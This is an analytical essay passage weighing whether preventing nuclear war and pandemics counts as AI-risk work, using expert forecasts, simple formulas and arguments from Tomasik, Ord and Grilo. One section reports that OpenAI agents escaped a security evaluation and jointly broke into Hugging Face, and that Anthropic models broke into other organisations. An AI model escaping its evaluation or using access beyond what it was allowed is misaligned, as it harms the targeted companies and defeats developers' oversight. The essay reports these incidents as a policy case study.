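Chernobyl is the best example of concern about one danger spreading to another. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the accident had shown him what a nuclear war would do, and in 1987 he and Ronald Reagan agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. But Gorbachev already wanted arms control, so the accident may have mattered little. Radiation also obviously links reactors to bombs, while a virus from an animal market has no such link to an AI system that disobeys its developers.

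### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 killed millions of people across almost every country, yet governments have struggled to finish an agreement even on pandemics. WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to 0, with 11 abstentions, including Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. The United States had already announced that it would leave the WHO, and left in January 2026. The agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

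Countries cannot yet sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement because negotiators left the hardest part for a later annex. The annex would set out how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and what they receive in return. Under Article 12, manufacturers that take part would aim to give the WHO rapid access during a pandemic to 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments, with at least half of that donated.

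Poorer countries want enforceable contracts that require companies using their samples to share the resulting products. Richer countries have resisted making every user sign one, Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reported in May 2026. The African group has proposed that samples and data always remain with countries or regions, and that manufacturers sign agreements to access them, according to Cullinan (2026), *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*.

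Negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex missed their May 2026 deadline, even though a new Ebola outbreak had begun. After another round of talks in November, they promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if they do, countries won't be able to sign the agreement until more than seven years after COVID-19 began. AI compute has recently doubled every nine months, and at that rate it would grow more than 600-fold in seven years.

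An AI agreement might be easier to reach because the United States and China dominate the field, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons in 1963. But AI would cause a dispute like the one over the annex, because countries that opened their laboratories to inspectors would want a guaranteed share of the benefits, and the leading companies would not want to promise it.

### The inoculation idea

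In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik considers whether a smaller disaster could work like a vaccine, doing some harm now but preventing worse harm later. His example is the United Nations, which was founded after the Second World War to prevent another such war. He also suggests that a danger such as climate change could give governments practice at cooperating before they have to cooperate on AI, which is harder. A severe enough threat might make them build the necessary institutions early.

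Tomasik calls this extremely speculative and argues that the opposite effect, in which a little of something leads to more of it, is usually stronger. For example, the Second World War would not have happened without the First. He thinks immune systems are one of the few exceptions. He adds that even if catastrophes improved the long-term future, nobody should support them, because so many people care about preventing them and there are better ways to encourage cooperation.

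The two world wars can support either side. Each led to an organisation meant to prevent another such war. The League of Nations, founded after the first, failed within 20 years. The great powers have not fought each other directly since 1945, but fear of nuclear weapons may explain that better than the United Nations does. Near misses fit the comparison with vaccines better than wars do, because people can learn about the danger from them with little harm.

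Institutions can also become useful for dangers their founders never considered. The Associated Press reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI in September 2026. The Second World War led to the creation of the UN, so it may have helped a little with AI 81 years later by providing a place to discuss it. A catastrophe during the AI transition would have to produce results much sooner to affect that transition.

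### After the Hugging Face breach

AI had its own focusing event between 11 and 13 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack killed nobody, so it was closer to a near miss than to a disaster. It was much easier to link to a remedy than a war or natural pandemic would be, because OpenAI's own systems had done the damage.

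The response was fast. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and in September it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the breach that month, Axios reported. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. On 25 September the US government announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents that resembles the hotline of 1963. Four days later President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

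The breach did not cause all of this. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models broke into three organisations, and OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites. According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission began investigating AI companies before OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. The accord is voluntary, and in mid-September Trump was still saying that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Within 12 weeks, a clear incident, ready proposals and organised supporters had produced promises but no binding federal law.

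A war or pandemic in the same weeks would probably have displaced some of these responses more than others. The year had already brought a war with Iran and an Ebola outbreak, but neither occupied most governments as COVID-19 had. OpenAI would still have had reason to pause its training, because it needed to regain control of its agents. Investigations by existing agencies might have continued slowly. The accord needed the president's time, and he would have had little to spare during a nuclear crisis. The channel with China would have been useful during a war between India and Pakistan, but very hard to arrange during one between the United States and China.

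War could also have changed how officials saw the incident. Hundreds of agents that can cooperate to break into a company's computers are alarming in peacetime, but a government under attack might have seen them as a weapon and given OpenAI a contract instead of investigating it.

Whether a catastrophe helps or harms AI policy overall therefore depends on how likely people are to blame AI for it. Suppose visible blame raises the chance of strong AI safeguards by G percentage points, while a catastrophe unconnected with AI lowers it by L points through distraction. The two effects balance when the chance that people blame AI is:

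break-even chance = L / (G + L)

With invented figures of G = 30 and L = 10, the break-even chance is 25 per cent. The chance for a natural pandemic would almost certainly be lower. The chance for a pandemic that someone engineered with widely available AI models might well be higher, if investigators found the evidence in time. For a nuclear war, G could be negative, because a government that blamed its enemy's AI might respond by speeding up its own AI development.

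## Whether preventing nuclear war and pandemics counts as AI risk work

Someone who wants to make AI safer could pay for alignment research, or could try to prevent a war that would make the AI transition more dangerous. Preventing the war is a good way to reduce AI risk only if its indirect benefit is large enough to compete. A short formula gives the size of that benefit:

indirect benefit = q × r × Δ

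Here q is the chance that the catastrophe happens before the AI transition ends, and r is the share of that chance that a project can remove. Δ is how many percentage points the catastrophe would add to the chance of a bad AI outcome. The product of q and Δ is the size of the catastrophe as a risk factor in Ord's sense, and the project can reduce it by the same share r.

Suppose that a nuclear war has a 2.5 per cent chance of happening during the AI transition, that a project removes 1 per cent of that chance, and that the war would raise the risk of a bad AI outcome by 10 percentage points. The project then lowers AI risk by 0.0025 percentage points. If AI risk is 10 per cent, which is Ord's estimate for this century, direct work on AI would do as much good by removing 0.025 per cent of that risk. The table repeats the calculation for other values of Δ.

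| Δ | Change in AI risk from removing 1% of the danger | Same change as a share of a 10% AI risk | Change from removing the danger entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Falls by 0.0025 points | 0.025% | Falls by 0.25 points |
| 2 points | Falls by 0.0005 points | 0.005% | Falls by 0.05 points |
| −3 points | Rises by 0.00075 points | 0.0075% | Rises by 0.075 points |

The last column gives upper bounds. In the example, eliminating the danger of nuclear war entirely would remove only a fortieth of the AI risk, even if such a war would have made the AI transition go much worse. Forecasters have tried to estimate q and r, but nobody has measured Δ. The evidence on how a catastrophe would affect chips, alignment research, racing and politics does not even establish whether Δ is positive.

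### How likely a nuclear catastrophe is

The largest survey of nuclear experts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert gave 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about 0.26 and 0.05 per cent a year.

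Earlier surveys do little to show which group is right. In 2005 a US senator's survey of 79 security experts gave a median estimate of a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but that was the most likely result even if the experts were right. Forecasts from different groups of superforecasters also fit together badly. In 2022 one group gave a 1.8 per cent chance, or about 0.06 per cent a year, that a nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Two years later, another group's forecast implied a slightly lower chance, 0.05 per cent a year, for a far smaller death toll. These estimates are good enough to distinguish a 5 per cent risk from a 50 per cent risk, but probably not a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent risk.

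A smaller nuclear attack is more likely. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, Vasco Grilo, a contractor for a charity that studies how to feed people after disasters, estimates that the chance of any nuclear explosion in war is 1.31 per cent a year, about five times the expert rate for 10 million deaths. He derived this from a forecasting website whose users gave a 29 per cent chance before 2050. A single small weapon would do almost nothing to the world's chips, but it might frighten governments enough to start a crash programme. The sum should therefore include smaller attacks too, with their own, probably lower, Δ.

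The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues divided the risk fairly evenly among five possible conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. But these conflicts differ greatly in how much they would affect AI risk. Suppose each accounts for a fifth of a 2.5 per cent chance, and that Δ is 8 points for a US–China war and 1 point for an India–Pakistan war. Eliminating the chance of a US–China war would then lower AI risk by 0.04 points, while eliminating the chance of an India–Pakistan war would lower it by only 0.005. Someone working on nuclear risk to reduce AI risk would therefore concentrate on preventing a US–China war, even though an India–Pakistan war might kill as many people.

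That person might also care less about whether the war was nuclear. The median expert in 2024 gave a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. If q is 25 per cent, r is 1 per cent and Δ is only 2 points, preventing an invasion would be worth 0.005 points, twice as much as in the first nuclear example. The experts gave these answers before the war with Iran in 2026, and few of them lived in East Asia.

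### Epidemics with and without AI help

Forecasts for epidemics depend heavily on how many deaths the question requires. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median expert gave 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments.

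Most of the participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. Tests by the Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Even so, the higher figure may not apply today. Good answers to a written test do not show that a model can guide a beginner through the physical work, and the experts might have given the test less weight if they had known how soon AI would pass it.

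*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. If AI gave an extra tenth of science and engineering undergraduates the ability to make a virus as complex as influenza, the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be much smaller than COVID-19 and would probably have almost no effect on AI development. Pandemics that could disrupt it badly are much less likely. In the Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.8 per cent chance, and biosecurity experts a 3 per cent chance, that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 (*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*). No survey here covers pandemics between these two sizes, such as another COVID-19. The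 2008 experts gave a 60 per cent chance of a natural pandemic with over a million deaths, which suggests that q is high for that range. Δ is probably low, because AI kept advancing through COVID-19.

Some of the best ways to prevent an AI-assisted epidemic are changes to AI itself. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median forecast rose to 1.25 per cent a year. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies made their safeguards much harder to get around and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Those two measures would remove nearly nine-tenths of the added risk. Strengthening AI safeguards is AI safety work by any definition, so there is little question about whether preventing this kind of epidemic counts.

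### How long the AI transition might last

A catastrophe can change the AI transition only if it happens before the transition ends, so q depends on AI timelines. If the yearly chance of the catastrophe is p and the transition has W years left:

q = 1 − (1 − p)^W

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects a short transition. It forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. Its members disagree about the timing. Brendan Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per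 cent by January 2035.

The transition would continue after an automated coder arrived, because many other kinds of intellectual work would remain. If AI took about three more years to do most of that work, Kokotajlo's forecast would leave a window of roughly five years from the end of 2026. The group assumes that AI advances as fast as technically possible. A political pause or a catastrophe would lengthen the window, and the delay from a catastrophe would leave time for another one before AI arrived.

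A panel of AI experts expects AGI much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047. Multiplying the experts' two answers gives about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

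Part of the gap comes from definitions. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of a human. AI could do most intellectual work without meeting that standard. The panel may also expect progress to be too slow. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed. The biology experts also expected o3's results later than they came.

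The table applies the formula to a five-year window, a ten-year window and the 24 years to 2050, with each yearly rate held constant.

| Catastrophe and source of the estimate | Yearly chance | 5 years | 10 years | 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 10 million deaths (experts) | 0.26% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 6% |
| Nuclear, 10 million deaths (superforecasters) | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Human-caused epidemic, 100,000 deaths, no added AI help (experts) | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3% | 7% |
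| The same with strong AI help (experts) | 1.5% | 7% | 14% | 30% |
| Engineered pandemic, a tenth of humanity (experts) | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Engineered pandemic, a tenth of humanity (superforecasters) | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.25% |

The 2.5 per cent in the first example is what nuclear experts' forecasts imply for a ten-year transition. The figure could be ten times lower or more than twice as high, depending on whose views about war and AI one accepts. A commenter on the online post *Near term focus robustness and flow through effects* argues that if AI comes soon, there are fewer years in which nuclear war can threaten it. The commenter therefore looked only about 20 years ahead when comparing emergency foods with work on AI.

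However, yearly rates may not stay constant, because a rapid AI takeoff could give governments new reasons to attack each other. If it multiplied the experts' estimate of yearly nuclear risk by five, q over five years would be about 6 per cent, the same as over 24 years at today's rate. A short transition reduces the value of preventing war only if those few years are about as peaceful as the present.

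### What half a billion dollars might buy

The share of the danger that a project removes, r, is usually the hardest number to find, but the nuclear survey allows a rough calculation. Experts' favourite policy was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states in a crisis. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25 per cent. They gave it a 15 per cent chance of coming into being, or 25 per cent if someone spent $500 million on campaigning for it and setting it up. The money therefore buys an extra 10 per cent chance of a 25 per cent reduction:

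r = (0.25 − 0.15) × 0.25 = 2.5 per cent

Superforecasters expected less from both the money and the network, and their estimates give 1.2 per cent. These percentages are products of medians from separate questions, so they may not match any one person's view. The next table combines them with a ten-year transition and a generous Δ of 10 points.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in ten years (q) | 2.5% | 0.5% |
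| Share removed by $500 million (r) | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Fall in AI risk if Δ = 10 | 0.006 points | 0.0006 points |
| Expected deaths prevented, at 10 million deaths per catastrophe | 6,250 | 600 |
| Cost per death prevented | $80,000 | About $830,000 |

McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research lowers AI risk by one point, while Beckstead's example implies an eighth of a point. By the experts' figures, the network would therefore reduce AI risk by as much as the whole alignment field does in 2 to 18 days. The network would be the cheaper way to reduce AI risk only if alignment research cost at least $10 billion a year, and it probably costs far less. Extra money for alignment research may achieve less than the field's average, which would narrow the gap, but the gap would be five times as wide if Δ were 2 points instead of 10.

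The delay before the network starts work also weakens the case for counting it as AI risk work. The forecasters were considering a decision to build it within three years. If it started work three years into a five-year transition, it could reduce the danger only in the last two years.

The network looks very good as a way to save lives. American government agencies commonly value preventing one death at over $10 million, many times the cost in either column. Ten million deaths is the smallest catastrophe the survey covered. At the 360 million direct deaths of a large nuclear exchange, the cost per death prevented would fall to between about $2,000 and $23,000. A government therefore has ample reason to pay for the network even if it has no opinion about AI.

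### Ord's and Tomasik's cases for prevention

Ord argues that some risk factors are large enough to be worth working on. In *The Precipice* he asks readers to estimate the existential risk of the next century, and then to estimate it again assuming the great powers will certainly not fight each other. He puts the difference at a percentage point or more, which is greater than his estimate for all natural risks together, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. A philanthropist or a young person choosing a career might therefore do more good by working to prevent great-power war than by looking for asteroids, although an asteroid could directly kill everyone and a war probably could not.

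This is a good argument against judging a danger only by its chance of causing extinction by itself. It does not show that preventing war is a better way to reduce AI risk than working on AI. Ord put AI risk at about ten percentage points, which is several times what he thought war adds to total existential risk. Which work is more useful depends on r for each. Ord's thought experiment also removes all danger of war at once, which no real project can do.

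Tomasik was more lukewarm in his 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He thought that preventing catastrophes was probably good for cooperation on AI, but he expected other work to do more. Promoting cooperation on AI directly addresses the problem itself, and he thought this work had less funding because philanthropists were less familiar with it. He also preferred strengthening international cooperation in general, because its effect would be more direct and he was surer that it would help. He would have reconsidered if catastrophe prevention had clearly been more neglected than these alternatives.

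He would also reduce the expected benefit to allow for outcomes that nobody can change. If there is an X per cent chance that what people do about an AI race affects the outcome, he multiplies the benefit by X, which he put above 33 per cent. In the first example, a factor of one-third would cut the benefit from 0.0025 to about 0.0008 points. This correction is right only if Δ leaves out the worlds in which AI would turn out the same with or without the war. If Δ already averages over those worlds, the correction discounts for them twice.

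Tomasik's reasons depend partly on conditions in 2013. Governments, companies and the public now pay far more attention to AI, and the United States and China have agreed to hold regular talks about it, so work on AI cooperation may no longer be the more neglected of the two. But his point about the number of steps still holds. An agreement about AI needs only to be made and kept, while a crisis network makes AI safer only if a war would otherwise have happened, the network would have stopped it, and the war would have made AI more dangerous.

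### Grilo's objection

Grilo thinks that people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on AI instead of nuclear war. He estimates the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion by combining the results of two calculations. The first multiplies the 1.31 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion by a 4.22 per cent chance that the world then produces too little food, and by a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage kills everyone. The second extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars.

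He anticipates the reply that a war could endanger the future through its effects on AI. He calls this a "regression to the inscrutable", a phrase he borrows from another writer. In the pattern he describes, people first defend a high estimate of existential risk by pointing to something researchers can study, such as famine after a nuclear war. When closer study shows that this risk is low, they keep their estimate and point instead to something nobody can study well, such as how a war would change the values of those who later build AI.

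Grilo is right that someone who has spent a career on nuclear war has a motive to find a new reason it matters whenever an old one fails. The objection is stronger against some routes than others. Researchers can count chip factories, measure how fast AI compute grows and test what happened to democracies in emergencies. They have much less evidence on whether survivors would give AI worse values. Even where the evidence is good, as it is for chips, it shows how long a delay might last but not whether the delay would help.

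The idea that much of a nuclear war's danger is indirect also predates Grilo's essay. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, agreed that today's arsenals were very unlikely to kill everyone directly, but warned that countries in an all-out war might also release biological weapons. If so, the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics can't be assessed separately, because a war could cause a pandemic.

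In the online discussion of *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a commenter argued to Grilo that a war between Russia and NATO could wreck the NATO economies and their chip supply, leaving China to dominate both world politics and AI. The commenter thought this would make permanent totalitarianism much more likely, even without a nuclear winter. Grilo replied that the United States might attack China to keep its position, and that hardly anyone had studied how much it matters which country builds AI. He said he would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war causing AI lock-in this century was below 1 in 100 million.

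Accepting that figure requires extraordinary confidence, because with q at 2.5 per cent, Δ would have to be below 0.00004 points. Another commenter made a general argument against such tiny numbers. Someone who thinks a risk is probably near zero, but sees a 10 per cent chance that it is over 0.001 per cent, must estimate it at 0.0001 per cent or more, because the estimate has to average over both possibilities. By the same reasoning, a 1 per cent chance that Δ is 10 points and a 99 per cent chance that it is zero give an average of 0.1 points, which is 2,500 times Grilo's limit.

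But the averaging argument is weaker for AI than for extinction, because Δ can be negative. A chance of extinction cannot be less than zero, so uncertainty can only raise a tiny estimate of it. If a war is as likely to lower AI risk by 10 points as to raise it by 10, the average effect is zero, and the same holds for equal and opposite effects of any size. Uncertainty alone therefore does not make preventing war valuable for AI, and anyone claiming that benefit needs reasons to think the harmful effects are larger or more likely. Grilo accepts that whether his extinction estimate captures what matters is a crucial question and that more research on it would be valuable.

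Grilo and his critic disagreed about the size of the danger but recommended nearly the same thing. The critic, who seems to have advised donors, had favoured giving less than 1 per cent of additional AI spending to nuclear work with no special connection to AI, because AI's own dangers looked larger, nearer, more neglected and easier to reduce.

### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who later worked on biosecurity, gave a related warning in a 2016 essay, *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. He imagines a man who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When someone says she cares more about human welfare, he answers that the opera is best for that too. The best project for one purpose is rarely the best for a quite different one, so although he could be right, he more likely says this because he wants to keep giving to the opera.

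Grilo applies the warning to nuclear war. He thinks the projects that prevent the most deaths are unlikely to be the ones that most improve the outcome of the AI transition, and that it is generally better to target that outcome directly. If someone ranked 100 projects by lives saved and again by their effect on AI, and the two rankings were unrelated, the chance that the same project came first in both would be 1 per cent. Real rankings are probably related, since a war that kills more people also tends to disrupt AI more, but the example of South Asia and Taiwan shows how much they can differ.

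Lewis's warning applies to the claim that one project is *best* for both purposes, not to the smaller claim that a project chosen to save lives also helps a little with AI. The commenter made only the smaller claim, and added that a nuclear project good enough to rival the best work for future generations would save so many people alive today that those lives should be most of the reason to fund it.

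A few projects may rank high on both lists for reasons anyone can check. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would stop some attackers whether or not AI had helped them. A channel between Washington and Beijing that handled both nuclear alarms and AI incidents would need only one set of trusted officials. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a seminar announcement for the same nuclear survey, reports that participants found a crisis communication system the most promising policy and thought a promise never to use nuclear weapons first mattered less. Someone choosing among nuclear policies for their effect on AI could start with that system, but would want it to include the countries and companies that lead in AI, which a nuclear expert might not request.

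### If a catastrophe would make AI safer

Δ could be negative. A war might cut off the supply of chips long enough for alignment research to catch up, or a pandemic might frighten governments into controlling dangerous technology. At Δ = −3, preventing the catastrophe would slightly raise the risk from AI, so AI risk would not be a reason to prevent it. But the catastrophe would still kill millions of people, which is sufficient reason to prevent it.

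An expected-lives calculation is a weak argument against this. With 8 billion people alive, a 3-point fall in the chance that AI kills everyone is worth 240 million expected lives, more than would die in many wars. But while the deaths in a nuclear war follow from physics and where people live, the 3-point fall is a guess, and different assumptions about racing, staff and politics would turn it into a rise. The calculation also compares the catastrophe only with doing nothing. Governments and companies can slow AI down on purpose, which would help alignment more per year of delay without killing anyone.

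In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik also rules out favouring a catastrophe, because so many people care about preventing one. He thinks that working against those people would be a bad way to get anything done and would break the ordinary rules that let people with different values live together. He also doubts that influencing catastrophes, in either direction, would be anyone's most effective way to improve the future. He advises anyone who becomes convinced that Δ is negative to look for projects that everyone can support, and to keep opposing catastrophes at least where that requires little sacrifice.

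His reasons are partly strategic, but even an exception that nobody found out about would be reckless, because Δ is hard to estimate. Most moral views also forbid allowing mass death for a speculative gain, whatever the strategy. In practice, a negative Δ should change only how people divide their effort. Someone concerned only with AI would work on AI and leave preventing war to others.

### Shelters and food reserves

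Shelters, food reserves and plans for rebuilding do not make a catastrophe less likely. They change how much harm it does, so they act on Δ instead of q. If a measure removes a share s of the harm to the AI transition:

indirect benefit of recovery measures = q × s × Δ

With q at 2.5 per cent and Δ at 10 points, food reserves that removed a tenth of the harm would lower AI risk by 0.025 points. Prevention and recovery also make each other less valuable. If policies halved the chance of war and reserves removed a fifth of the remaining harm, together they would reduce the expected harm by 60 per cent, not 70, because the reserves would help in only half as many cases.

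Tomasik's essay does not support recovery measures. He wants to avoid the disorder that would push countries into an AI race, and shelters help only after that disorder has begun. He also fears that people who feel protected will take more risks. If reserves made leaders a fraction m more likely to go to war, the reserves would still lower AI risk overall as long as the share of the harm they removed, s, was greater than m/(1 + m). For m = 5 per cent, s would have to be at least 4.8 per cent. His last reason is that survivors might go on to cause suffering on a vast scale. Readers who do not share his view of the future will count survival in favour of shelters.

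The sign of s is not obvious. Hunger and fear make people hurry and obey, so feeding them should help keep governments calm and legislatures open. But food reserves in Taiwan and South Korea would also keep chip workers working and shorten the delay to AI, which is bad if the delay was helping. Every doubt about Δ therefore applies to recovery measures too, and it is also unclear which part of the harm they remove.

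Where the food goes also matters. Grilo thinks preventing starvation in poor countries during a nuclear winter could be a cost-effective way to save lives, but would hardly affect the long-term future because those countries have little influence over technologies such as AI. His critic would also judge such aid by the usual measure, lives saved per dollar. This is a reason to fund it for the sake of the people it feeds, and not to describe it as AI risk work.

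Grilo also doubts that new sources of food are the best protection. He calculates that, under the famine models' most generous assumptions about sharing and waste, the world could feed everyone after a war that put up to about 84 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The problem in any smaller war would therefore be distribution. A reviewer of his essay replied that production affects distribution, because governments that know they can produce emergency food are less likely to stop exporting. An agreement to keep food trade open would save lives and might also make governments less desperate.

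Prevention has another advantage for people concerned about AI. *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks*, an essay from a 2022 research programme in Cambridge, argues that efforts to reduce nuclear risk should put preventing every kind of nuclear war ahead of preventing or preparing for the worst ones. The usual reason for preparing for the worst is that only an extreme war could threaten human survival, but a smaller war could disrupt the AI transition. Even if it caused no famine and stored food went unused, it could end cooperation between the countries that build AI.
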